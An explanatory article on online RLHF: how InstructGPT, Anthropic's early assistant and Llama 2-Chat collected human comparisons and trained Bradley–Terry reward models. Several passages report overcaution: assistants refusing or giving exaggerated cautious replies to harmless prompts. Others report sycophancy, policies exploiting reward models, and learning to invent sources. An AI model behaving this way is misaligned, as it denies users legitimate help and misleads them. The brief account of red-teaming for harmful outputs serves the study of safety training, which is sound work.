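# Online RLHF in Deployed Assistants: How InstructGPT, Claude and Llama 2 Were Trained on Fresh Human Preferences

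## What RLHF is and what makes it online

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A company pays raters to compare answers to the same request and mark the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict those preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta later used it to turn text predictors into assistants. Under one definition, RLHF is online when raters judge answers from the current model and their judgements are used in the next round of training. The research literature also uses "online" in a second way that is easy to confuse with the first, and the best-known assistants were online to quite different degrees.

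### Why a text predictor is a poor assistant

A language model is first trained to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers feed it an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next. To generate text, the software repeatedly draws a token from those probabilities and adds it to the text so far. Pretraining produces wide knowledge and fluent prose, but it does not account for what a user wants. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "objective mismatch" because training rewards the model for capturing the statistics of language, while the user has a goal. For many requests, such as the paper's example of asking for something funny, nobody can write that goal as a formula to train on directly.

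Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave a more everyday example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, the company's pretrained model, might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how the text would continue on some random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, replied in one sentence that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back for everyone to see.

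GPT-3 presumably had the facts for that answer already. Because InstructGPT's training took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, OpenAI suggested in its announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities that users had struggled to draw out by careful wording. Even so, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

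### One prompt through three stages

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, sets out the three-stage outline that most later accounts follow. The Moon-landing prompt can illustrate it.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A rater writes a good answer for a six-year-old, other raters write answers to thousands of other prompts, and the model trains to imitate them, still by predicting the next token. This gets the model to answer the question instead of continuing the text. But as Chaudhari and colleagues point out, imitation offers no way to learn from bad answers, so the model is never penalized for making something up.

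The next step is to train a reward model. The fine-tuned model generates several answers to the Moon prompt. Suppose one tells the story in two plain sentences and another explains orbital mechanics. A rater marks the story as better. A judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another is called a comparison. From many comparisons, the reward model learns to score any response to a prompt, with higher scores for responses that people would tend to prefer. Anthropic calls it a "preference model" in its papers.

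In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model receives the Moon prompt again, this time without a human answer. It generates a response, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the language model in small, limited steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. No rater reads any of these responses. Chaudhari and colleagues explain that the reward model stands in for people because reinforcement learning needs more feedback than they could practically give in real time.

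Other developers changed parts of this outline. For Anthropic's early assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) skipped supervised training on human-written answers. They started from a model trained to behave as if a prompt had already told it to be helpful, honest and harmless, a step they likened to simple prompting. At Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, for a long time used rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method than PPO. They sampled several responses, kept the one with the highest score, and trained the model to imitate it.

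### Policy, reference model and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the text generated so far, the action is the next token, and the policy consists of the probabilities the model gives to each possible token. Ouyang and colleagues instead treated the whole response as a single action, so each episode had one prompt, one response and one reward.

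The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. For InstructGPT, it was the SFT model. Because the reward model only approximates human preferences, a policy trained solely to maximise its score would drift towards whatever scores best, however odd. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximise by declining to answer anything. To limit this drift, developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

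Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that movement. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, averaged over responses in proportion to how often the policy gives them.

A toy case shows how this works. Suppose that only two responses to the Moon prompt exist, the plain story and the physics lecture, and that the reference model gives each of them half the time. After some training, the policy tells the story 80% of the time. The KL divergence is then

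0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19.

The figure would be 0 if the policy had not changed, and about 0.64 if it told the story 99% of the time.

Suppose the reward model scores the story at 2 and the lecture at 0, and the penalty is one point per unit of KL divergence. The 80% policy has an average score of 1.6 and a penalty of 0.19, for a total of 1.41. The 99% policy has an average score of 1.98 and a penalty of 0.64, for a total of 1.34. The total is highest at about 88%, so even a perfectly optimised policy would give the lecture about 12% of the time. With a weaker penalty, the best policy would tell the story more often. Real models have far too many possible responses to list, so developers estimate the divergence from a sample of the policy's responses.

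### Two meanings of "online"

Both the responses and the human judgements used in this process can become outdated. During PPO the policy keeps generating new responses, but the reward model can only score them by extrapolating from comparisons that raters made before this stage began, usually on responses from an earlier model. Whether such training counts as online depends on whether the term refers to the responses or the judgements.

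Some authors call RLHF online whenever the current policy generates responses during training, no matter who or what scores them. In *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Gao, Song and colleagues (2024) treat the reward model's score as a signal from the environment and so class ordinary RLHF as online, though they concede that the field has no unified definition. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise classes the original form of RLHF as online, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on a stored set of comparisons without a separate reward model, as offline.

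Other authors call RLHF online only if it uses fresh labels, meaning new human comparisons of responses from the current policy or a recent one. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) defines online RLHF by its collection of real-time human preferences on newly generated output. Xiong and colleagues use the term "offline PPO", which would make no sense in the other usage. The same training run, PPO against a fixed reward model, is therefore online for Gao and colleagues but offline for Xiong and colleagues.

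The distinction matters because fresh human comparisons and fresh samples have different benefits. A fixed reward model gains no new information about what people want, however many responses it scores. As the policy changes, its responses look less like the ones raters judged, and the scores become less trustworthy. Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" unless it is exposed to the new kind of response, which is why they gathered new comparisons before each round of tuning. Fresh samples let training act on what the policy generates now, including its mistakes, rather than on old text. A claim that online training beats offline training could concern either benefit. *Explicit Preference Optimization*, for instance, cites several papers in which online learning often gives better results, but "online" there refers to fresh samples, so the citation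 isn't evidence that a company should pay for new human comparisons every week.

The algorithm also does not determine whether RLHF is online. Gao and colleagues note that DPO, the standard example of an offline method, can run online if an evaluator judges new responses as the model generates them. Bai and colleagues call their own method "iterated online RLHF", which they note is an unconventional use of "online" because they train a new model in each round. The term would normally suggest one model that keeps learning.

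### Four designs

*Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) describes an ideal case in which a person judges every response the model generates. This usually costs too much, so developers use a fixed collection of comparisons instead. Most of the interesting methods fall between these two approaches, and *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) distinguishes two of them. In iterative RLHF, developers collect a large batch of comparisons between updates because updating a large model is expensive. In the sequential setting, developers update the policy after every comparison.

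An early OpenAI experiment came fairly close to continuous labelling. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters supplied labels throughout the PPO run, which paused whenever the raters fell behind schedule. The researchers still updated the reward model only at intervals, training it once at the start and retraining it 19 times during the run.

| Design | Responses used to train the policy | Human comparisons and what they feed | How often they are new | Example |
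|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully offline | A fixed set | A fixed set | Never | DPO in its original form |
| Fresh samples, old labels | New ones from the current policy | A fixed set, behind a fixed reward model | Responses throughout training; comparisons never | One pass through the three InstructGPT stages |
| Periodic rounds of fresh labels | New ones, at least once a round | A new batch each round, then a new reward model and a new version of the policy | Every round, for instance weekly | Bai and colleagues; Touvron and colleagues |
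| Continuous fresh labels | New ones from the current policy | A steady stream during training, with frequent updates to the reward model | Throughout training; at the limit, an update after every comparison | *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, approximately |

### Three assistants, online to different degrees

InstructGPT's training was closest to using fresh samples with old labels. Ouyang and colleagues say that developers can repeat the reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages indefinitely, collecting new comparisons on the best policy so far. They did only a little of this themselves, since most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from models trained with PPO. Anthropic went much further with its assistant of April 2022. Bai and colleagues had raters compare responses from their latest models, mixed the new comparisons with the old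 ones, and retrained both the reward model and the policy, repeating the cycle roughly weekly for about five weeks. Those rounds collected comparisons on helpfulness only, so the assistant's harmlessness training still relied on earlier data. Llama 2-Chat, Meta's assistant of 2023, went through five versions, which Touvron and colleagues number RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, while human comparisons arrived in weekly batches. The team used only rejection sampling fine-tuning until the fourth version, and later added PPO on top. Rejection sampling draws all its responses from the policy as it stood at the start of a round, so for most of its development Llama 2-Chat had regular fresh labels but refreshed its samples less often than a PPO run does.

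All three accounts are historical, and even when new they did not always match the product. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API in January 2022, but disclosed in a footnote to the announcement that the deployed models used a "similar but slightly different" training method from the one in the paper. The Anthropic paper describes a research predecessor of Claude, though researchers sometimes cite it as "Claude", as Xiong and colleagues do. Claude's current training method is not fully public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released that July, refers to post-training and fine-tuning aimed at the values in a document called Claude's constitution, and mentions that crowd workers help to improve the company's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. Its description of the training process names no algorithm and does not say how often, if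 at all, Anthropic trains a new reward model on new human comparisons.

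## Preparing the first model and collecting comparisons

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each turned a pretrained model into a rough assistant before collecting comparisons, because raters can teach a model little until it at least attempts what people ask. A pretrained model asked to explain the Moon landing may instead write more requests of the same kind. A rater could rank several such outputs, but the ranking would contain almost no information about what makes an explanation good.

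### The first assistant

OpenAI wanted its SFT examples to look like real requests, but at first it had few of these because customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions and OpenAI had no model yet that handled them well. It therefore had raters write the first prompts as well as the answers. For some prompts, raters invented a task themselves. Others consisted of an instruction with several worked examples, such as tweets paired with the sentiment they express. A third kind matched uses that people had described when they applied for access to OpenAI's API. To keep those applications anonymous, one rater first rewrote them as vague task descriptions for the others to work from. The model trained on this material went into beta on the API in early 2021, and its users then supplied most of the prompts for the rest of the project.

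The final SFT set had 12,725 training prompts, 11,295 from raters and 1,430 from customers. This count overstates how much separate writing went into the set, because when a rater supplied an instruction with several worked examples, the researchers made several training prompts from it by picking different subsets of the examples. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for raters' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts.

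The researchers trained GPT-3 on this set for 16 passes. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting example answers it had not seen, but further passes kept improving both its reward-model scores and its human ratings. The researchers therefore chose the final SFT model by reward-model score rather than by how well it predicted those answers. For the models that went on to reinforcement learning, they used a version trained for two passes with some pretraining text mixed in.

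At Meta, Touvron and colleagues started from public collections of instructions and answers, but many of these lacked the variety and quality that a dialogue assistant needs. The team set aside millions of third-party examples and had vendors' annotators write a much smaller number more carefully, which notably improved the results. The annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers. One published prompt is a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements, with a line for each. Another is a request for a brutal, foul-mouthed roast, and the annotator's answer declines and suggests constructive feedback instead.

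Meta stopped at 27,540 handwritten examples, none of them from its users. The researchers had checked 180 examples by hand, comparing the human answers with ones sampled from the fine-tuned model, and were surprised to find that the model's were often just as good. Once a model writes about as well as the people teaching it, another handwritten answer adds little, but a person may still be able to tell which of two answers is better. The team therefore shifted its annotation effort towards comparisons. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, that it is far easier for both people and AI models to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Meta's check was small and informal, and it supports stopping at some point but not skipping the examples altogether.

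Instead of demonstrations, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used context distillation, which trains the effect of a prompt into the model. Their prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant and gave some sample conversations. Without this training, the prompt would have to precede every request and take up part of the model's input.

The procedure has three steps. The researchers first assembled ordinary passages of text, half from the pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. They laid the Stack Exchange material out as conversations, with the question as the user's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's. They then put the assistant prompt in front of each passage, ran a pretrained model with 52 billion parameters over it, and stored the 50 most likely next tokens at each position with their probabilities. Finally they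 fine-tuned a model on the same passages without the prompt, so that its probabilities came to match the stored ones. The loss at each position is the KL divergence

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the stored probability of a token and qᵢ is the probability that the model now gives it without the prompt. The sum has 51 terms, because all tokens outside the top 50 count together as one.

Suppose the prompt raises the chance that a reply opens with "Sure" from 10% to 40%. If we treat all other tokens as one, the loss at that position starts at 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.1) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.9) ≈ 0.31. It reaches zero when the model opens with "Sure" 40% of the time without the prompt. Bai and colleagues trained on 350 million tokens this way, and the resulting model performed about as well as the original did with the prompt. That is roughly the best the method can do, since it only copies behaviour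 the prompt already produces. The new model was good enough to show to raters, and it was the only one the team had at the start of the project.

### Making one comparison

InstructGPT's raters mostly judged answers to prompts that other people had written. Of the 33,207 prompts in the reward-model training set, 26,584 came from customers, who had typed them into the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models directly. Each time users switched to an InstructGPT model there, OpenAI showed them an alert that it could use their prompts to train future versions. It also told developers this in a Slack message when it launched the beta. The researchers left out prompts from customers' finished applications because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground. They also removed prompts that shared a long opening with another, took at most about 200 from any one customer, and filtered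 the training prompts for personal information. The remaining prompts were over 96% English. Nearly half asked for a piece of writing, and 12% were open questions.

For each prompt, the rater saw between four and nine responses, mostly from SFT models. Viewing them one at a time, the rater first scored each from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it failed to follow the instruction, contained violence or would be out of place in a customer assistant. The rater then ranked all the responses from best to worst, with ties where two seemed about equally good. The reward model trained on this ranking, with the ties left out.

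Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to work out what the user had wanted, and to skip a prompt if that was very unclear. When labeling training data, raters were to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, but the instructions for the final evaluations reversed this order because truthfulness and harmlessness were what the researchers "really care about". The researchers had put off deciding when the model should refuse requests, partly because different applications carry different risks and partly because a model that learns to refuse may start refusing harmless requests.

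Anthropic's raters wrote their own prompts in live conversations with the assistant. A rater could ask for help with any text-based task, and the assistant gave two responses, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from different ones. The rater picked the more helpful and honest response and marked the strength of the preference on a scale that, according to Lambert, had eight points and therefore no option for a tie. The conversation then continued from the chosen response, typically producing about four comparisons in total. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest grade of preference and treated the rest alike.

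Raters first used the context-distilled model. Next, the system generated several responses from the same model, usually 16, and showed raters the one that an early reward model scored highest. This is rejection sampling without the fine-tuning step. Finally, raters used a succession of RLHF models, often with several deployed at once. In that phase, raters hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork could also rewrite a response. If the rewrite was better, the researchers recorded a comparison between it and the original instead of the rater's choice. This affected less than 10% of the data from that phase.

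Meta's procedure was closer to Anthropic's but recorded more about each pair. The annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two responses from different variants of the model. To make the responses differ more, the team also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. The annotator then rated the chosen response as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Bai and colleagues had discarded such detail, but Touvron and colleagues later used it in training their reward model. They preferred pairs to longer rankings mainly because this let them collect a wider variety of prompts.

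Annotators at Meta worked on helpfulness and safety separately. For safety, they wrote adversarial prompts, meaning ones designed to provoke a bad response, and also labeled which responses were safe. In 18% of the safety pairs, the preferred response was safe and the other was not; in 47% both were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe. The team left out any pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe response to a safe one. Lambert notes that the chosen response is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong. Without the safety label, a choice between two unsafe responses would look the same as a choice between two safe ones.

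The projects also differed in whether the rater had written the prompt, and both arrangements have drawbacks. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters, who were usually reading a stranger's request, may have misjudged what the person wanted. A rater who wrote the prompt knows what it meant, but may also like being agreed with. Lambert reports an open question, inspired by the InstructGPT researcher John Schulman, about whether someone else should do the judging to avoid sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or echoing their opinions. Using a second person would have been impractical for the live, many-turn conversations that Anthropic and Meta collected, because the rater has to pick a response before the conversation can continue.

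### Who the raters were, and how often they agreed

OpenAI and Meta chose annotators whose judgement resembled the researchers' own. OpenAI's candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked responses and wrote answers to sensitive prompts. The flexible cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers on flagging and on ranking, and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. Of the 19 annotators who answered a later survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

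Meta gave prospective annotators four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. The second had 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing answers, and candidates needed 80% agreement with Meta's criteria to pass. In the third, candidates graded and ranked answers, and passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26 of 31 questions. In the fourth, they wrote responses to at least six prompts, and the researchers graded the responses by hand.

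Anthropic instead chose workers who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the assistant. Bai and colleagues guessed that these people would also be good at judging it, and they could check writing quickly. They invited experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and found that about 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. They read samples of these workers' conversations, kept the workers whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied, and added others from Upwork. They did not filter anyone on agreement, hoping that a large and varied set of judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more strictly checked one.

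| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant of April 2022 | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | About 40 contractors, from Upwork and the data company Scale AI | About 30 regular workers and a larger occasional group, from Mechanical Turk and Upwork | Vendors' annotators, in growing numbers |
| Screening | Flagging, ranking and writing, checked against researchers | Spot checks of writing; no filter on agreement | Four tests of language skills, judgement and writing |
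| Examples for the first model | 12,725 prompts with answers | None written by raters | 27,540 prompts with answers |
| Data for the reward model | 33,207 prompts, each with a ranking of 4 to 9 responses | Helpfulness comparisons: 44,000 base, 52,000 rejection sampling, 22,000 online. Harmlessness comparisons: 42,000 base, 2,000 rejection sampling, none online | 1,418,091 comparisons, helpfulness and safety together |
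| Agreement | 72.6% among raters | About 63% between raters and researchers | Higher for clearly different responses than for similar ones |

The sizes in this table are in different units. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each InstructGPT prompt produced between 6 and 36 pairs. The 33,207 prompts could therefore have produced about 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before the researchers dropped ties. InstructGPT's dataset may have been larger than Anthropic's, even though its number in the table is smaller.

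Pairs from one ranking also carry overlapping information. Someone who has put A above B and B above C has already decided between A and C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, and it takes about 18.5 yes-or-no answers to identify one, so the 36 pairs in such a ranking contain no more information than about 18 or 19 independent choices. Ranking still saves the rater work, since it means reading nine responses, while 36 separate pairs would mean reading 72.

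Anthropic and Meta both counted pairs, and by Meta's count it collected about eight and a half times as many as Anthropic had published. The two counts aren't exactly comparable, because Anthropic's figures leave out the weakest preferences, while Meta's total includes pairs that the annotator marked as negligibly different or unsure. Comparisons from the same conversation also share much of their text, and Anthropic's 44,000 base comparisons on helpfulness come from perhaps 11,000 conversations.

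The 72.6% agreement rate is less impressive than it sounds, because two raters choosing at random would agree on half of all pairs. If every pair has one answer that most people would choose, and each rater independently chooses it with the same probability a, then two raters agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². This equals 72.6% when a is about 84%, so a single rater would depart from the majority view on roughly one pair in six. This is only a rough guide to the noise, because real pairs vary a great deal in difficulty. Ouyang and colleagues considered their rate quite high for such a complex task, and it was close to the 73% agreement between researchers in an earlier project on summaries.

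Anthropic's 63% instead measures how often raters agreed with the company's researchers. It comes from about 320 examples, which the researchers suspected were a poor sample because the reward model also did worse on them than on the full test set. On these examples, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. Bai and colleagues called the average agreement "poor" compared with the InstructGPT work, but the ten-point gap does not measure how much worse Anthropic's raters were.

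Some evidence suggests that agreement isn't a good measure of a rater. OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same vendors without screening them, and they agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. When Anthropic had workers review each other's conversations, those who raised difficult subjects tended to get low agreement scores, since good responses to hard questions are hard to tell apart. Meta's annotators also agreed less on similar responses than on clearly different ones. Researchers therefore can't tell from a low agreement rate alone whether the raters were careless or the model's responses were similarly good. The usual remedy is to give all raters some of the same items and check their answers against ones the researchers settled in advance, but this did not suit Anthropic's open-ended conversations with models that kept changing.

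### Where the labels went wrong

Some rater mistakes are systematic, so more data of the same kind would not average them out. Anthropic's raters often preferred responses with links that did not work. Bai and colleagues had told them that "lying isn't helpful" and had warned, in a page of fuller instructions, that the assistant had no internet access and very often made websites up. Raters could have caught the invented links by clicking on them. But the researchers had not expected much fact-checking, and they paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task, which rewarded quick conversations and may partly explain the raters' choices. Each such choice trained the reward model to score an answer with an invented source higher, and training a policy on those scores encourages it to invent more.

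Lambert also notes that raters can give too much weight to how a response begins, or favour long answers, certain formatting and agreement with their own opinions. This last bias, sycophancy, is harder to detect and correct for in training than biases toward length and formatting, because written criteria for raters seldom cover it.

The problem with Anthropic's harmlessness data came from the task, which was red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Raters tried to get the assistant to use toxic language or help with crimes such as bank robbery. At each turn they picked the more harmful of two responses, and the researchers counted the other as better. The conversation then continued from the harmful response, just as helpfulness conversations continued from the helpful one.

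Suppose a rater asks how to rob a bank and gets two responses, a curt refusal and some tips. The rater picks the tips, so both responses at the next turn continue a conversation in which the assistant has already started to help. The reward model can learn from this session that the refusal was better than the tips, but the session includes no response that explains what is wrong with the plan and tries to talk the person out of it. Bai and colleagues called an assistant that could do this a "hostage negotiator". They concluded that their data had taught the model what to avoid but, beyond the first turn, had given it no examples of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request.

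On data like these, a flat "I can't answer that" is probably enough for a very good score, and it is much easier to learn than a useful reply. Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who had expressed any displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. For future work, they recommended that raters choose the best response even while red-teaming.

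They did not do so from the start for two reasons. Letting raters steer conversations toward more harmful responses allowed them to explore the model's weaknesses fully, which suited other research at the company. Also, in early versions of the task, raters who were asked to provoke harm but pick the least harmful response sometimes got confused and mislabelled the data, so the better design also needs clearer instructions.

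Meta avoided Anthropic's mistake by having safety annotators pick the response they preferred and by giving the model handwritten refusals to copy, such as the reply to the roast request. But in a third of safety pairs, both responses were unsafe, so the model could learn only which was less bad. Touvron and colleagues also found that as they added safety data, Llama 2-Chat responded more cautiously to innocent prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about a dessert called "sex in a pan".

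### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Much less is public about how companies collect comparisons now. Lambert (2026) calls this one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline and says that no openly released model yet comes with all of its human preference data and a description of how the developer collected it. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models are in the HelpSteer series from NVIDIA's Nemotron team. One of them, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), is an open set of comparisons by human annotators across a range of tasks and languages.

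An open set like *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives a smaller team a good supply of labels without the cost of hiring raters. But unless the team is training the same family of models, the raters judged some other model's responses, which makes the labels old rather than fresh in the terms used here. Lambert cites research in which preferences on responses from the model in training or a close relative worked better than popular collections of many models' responses.

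Fresh comparisons usually come from a specialist vendor. Lambert describes a small contract as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks, with a delivery each week. The customer and vendor first agree on detailed instructions. The early batches partly test where those instructions fail, so the customer can expect to discard more of them than later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see its model improve. Customers have to book work in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, weeks ahead, and they can't always postpone it if they aren't ready. An inexperienced team may end up paying people to compare responses from a model it no longer trains. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used to train a final model.

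This is one practitioner's description, and it names few customers or prices, so it is better evidence of what such a project involves than of what any particular laboratory does. It does show that fresh labels are hard to arrange, because the raters, a working version of the current model and a training pipeline that can use the results all have to be ready in the same few weeks. Many newcomers use AI judgements or a ready-made reward model instead.

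People still do much of the work. Lambert reports that professional workforces generate the datasets for the most popular models, and that much of the other human effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do. In 2022 Bai and colleagues argued that companies should separate alignment data from commercial data and share the alignment data openly, and they published their own helpfulness comparisons. However, vendors' standard contracts often forbid customers to release the data they buy. For the newest models, outsiders do not know how many of the comparisons came from people and how many from other AI systems.

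## Turning comparisons into a reward model

A comparison records only that one response beat another, but reinforcement learning needs a score for every response the policy generates, and raters will never see most of them. To get these scores, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all used the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for turning the results of pairwise contests into scores. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* dates the model to 1952.

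### Scores, odds and Elo points

Suppose each response has a strength, which is a positive number, and its chance of winning a comparison is its share of the two strengths added together. A response of strength 3 then beats one of strength 1 three times out of four. A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so it is easier to work with a score r and let the strength be exp(r), which is always positive. The chance that response A beats response B is

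P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives the form on the right. It is the logistic function, usually written σ, of the difference between the scores.

Suppose the reward model scores the two answers to the Moon-landing prompt, giving the plain story 1.2 and the physics lecture 0.2. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters would prefer the story 73% of the time. A difference of 0 means an even split, 2 means 88% and 4 means 98%.

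Bai and colleagues also convert scores into Elo points, the units of chess ratings. The Elo formula has the same form but uses powers of 10 and divides the difference by 400, so one unit of score equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. A lead of 174 Elo points gives a 1 / (1 + 10^(−174/400)) chance of being preferred, which is again 73%. They used preference-model scores for predictions and Elo points for the choices raters made when chatting with two models at once.

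The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the raters' own example answers averaged 0. Because raters only compared answers to the same prompt, nothing in the formula ties the scores on one prompt to the scores on another. In principle, a poem that scores 1.2 need not be a better answer than tax advice that scores 0.2. Meta checked whether this mattered in practice by having three annotators grade individual answers from 1 to 7. The scores tracked the grades well overall, so Meta considered them suitable for judging single answers.

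Giving each response one number is still a strong assumption. If A scores 2 points higher than B, and B scores 2 points higher than C, the model has to predict that A beats C 98% of the time, whatever raters would choose. Bai and colleagues expected the true gap between A and C to be smaller than 4. The RLHF Book's lecture adds that people's preferences drift during labelling, depend on context and framing, and can even be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences also involve several qualities, which a single score has to weigh in some fixed way.

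### The training loss

Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)).

If the rater picked the story, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picked the lecture, which the model gave a 27% chance, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. A model that scored the two equally would have a loss of 0.69 either way. Some papers, including Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), write the loss as ln(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(preferred))), which is the same function.

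Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the rejected response. That probability is 0.27 if the rater chose the story and 0.73 if the rater chose the lecture. The model therefore learns most from comparisons it gets wrong and little from pairs where it already scores the chosen response much higher.

Suppose that 100 raters judge this pair and 73 prefer the story. Widening the gap beyond 1 would raise the total loss on the other 27 comparisons by more than it would lower the total on those 73. The average loss is lowest, at about 0.58, when the gap is 1. The gap therefore reflects how consistently people choose one response over the other, not how much better it is. If every rater found the story very slightly better, the loss would keep falling as the gap widened, so the best fit would be an enormous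 gap.

Meta tried to put some of the missing information back by subtracting from the difference a margin m, which depended on how strongly the annotator had preferred the chosen response:

loss = −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected) − m).

In one version, m was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for a near-tie. If the rater had marked the story as significantly better, the margin would cancel its lead of 1 and the loss would be 0.69. The gap would have to reach 2 for the loss to fall back to 0.31.

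Adding the margin improved accuracy only slightly on Meta's helpfulness test set, from 62.5% to 63.0% overall and from 79.1% to 80.4% on the clearest pairs. Tripling the margin raised accuracy on the clearest pairs to 80.7% but slightly lowered it on near-ties. The margin also pushed scores towards two extremes, which concerned the team because PPO can be sensitive to how rewards are distributed. It also means that the gap between two scores no longer converts directly into the probability that one response is preferred, because training computes that probability from the gap minus the margin. According to Lambert's RLHF Book, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale.

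### From language model to reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a different last layer. The original layer turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next token. Developers replace it with a layer that outputs a single number, which they read at the end of the response. Anthropic added a special end-of-context token and read the number there, which appeared to improve the results. The rest of the network keeps what it learned about language in pretraining, so the comparisons only have to teach it what people like.

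Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model because it reasoned that differences in what the two models had learned could lead the reward model to favour invented facts. The starting point seems to have mattered little at OpenAI. The main text of the InstructGPT paper describes a reward model built from the SFT model, but according to an appendix, the final one was built from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public language datasets. Ouyang and colleagues made this choice mostly for historical reasons and found similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or the SFT model.

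OpenAI used one reward model, with 6 billion parameters, for InstructGPT policies of every size up to 175 billion. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could predict held-out comparisons better, but its training was less stable. This was a particular problem because OpenAI also used the reward model to initialise PPO's value function, a network that predicts the reward still to come. Running a reward model and value function of that size would also have required far more compute. In preliminary experiments, the smaller reward model led to equally good policies.

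Bai and colleagues trained preference models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were more accurate and harder for a policy to exploit. For helpfulness data, they fitted the formula

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000),

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. The second coefficient is about twice the first, so doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the size of the model. This is a fit to one kind of data, though, and the pattern looked quite different when the team trained on comparisons of summaries.

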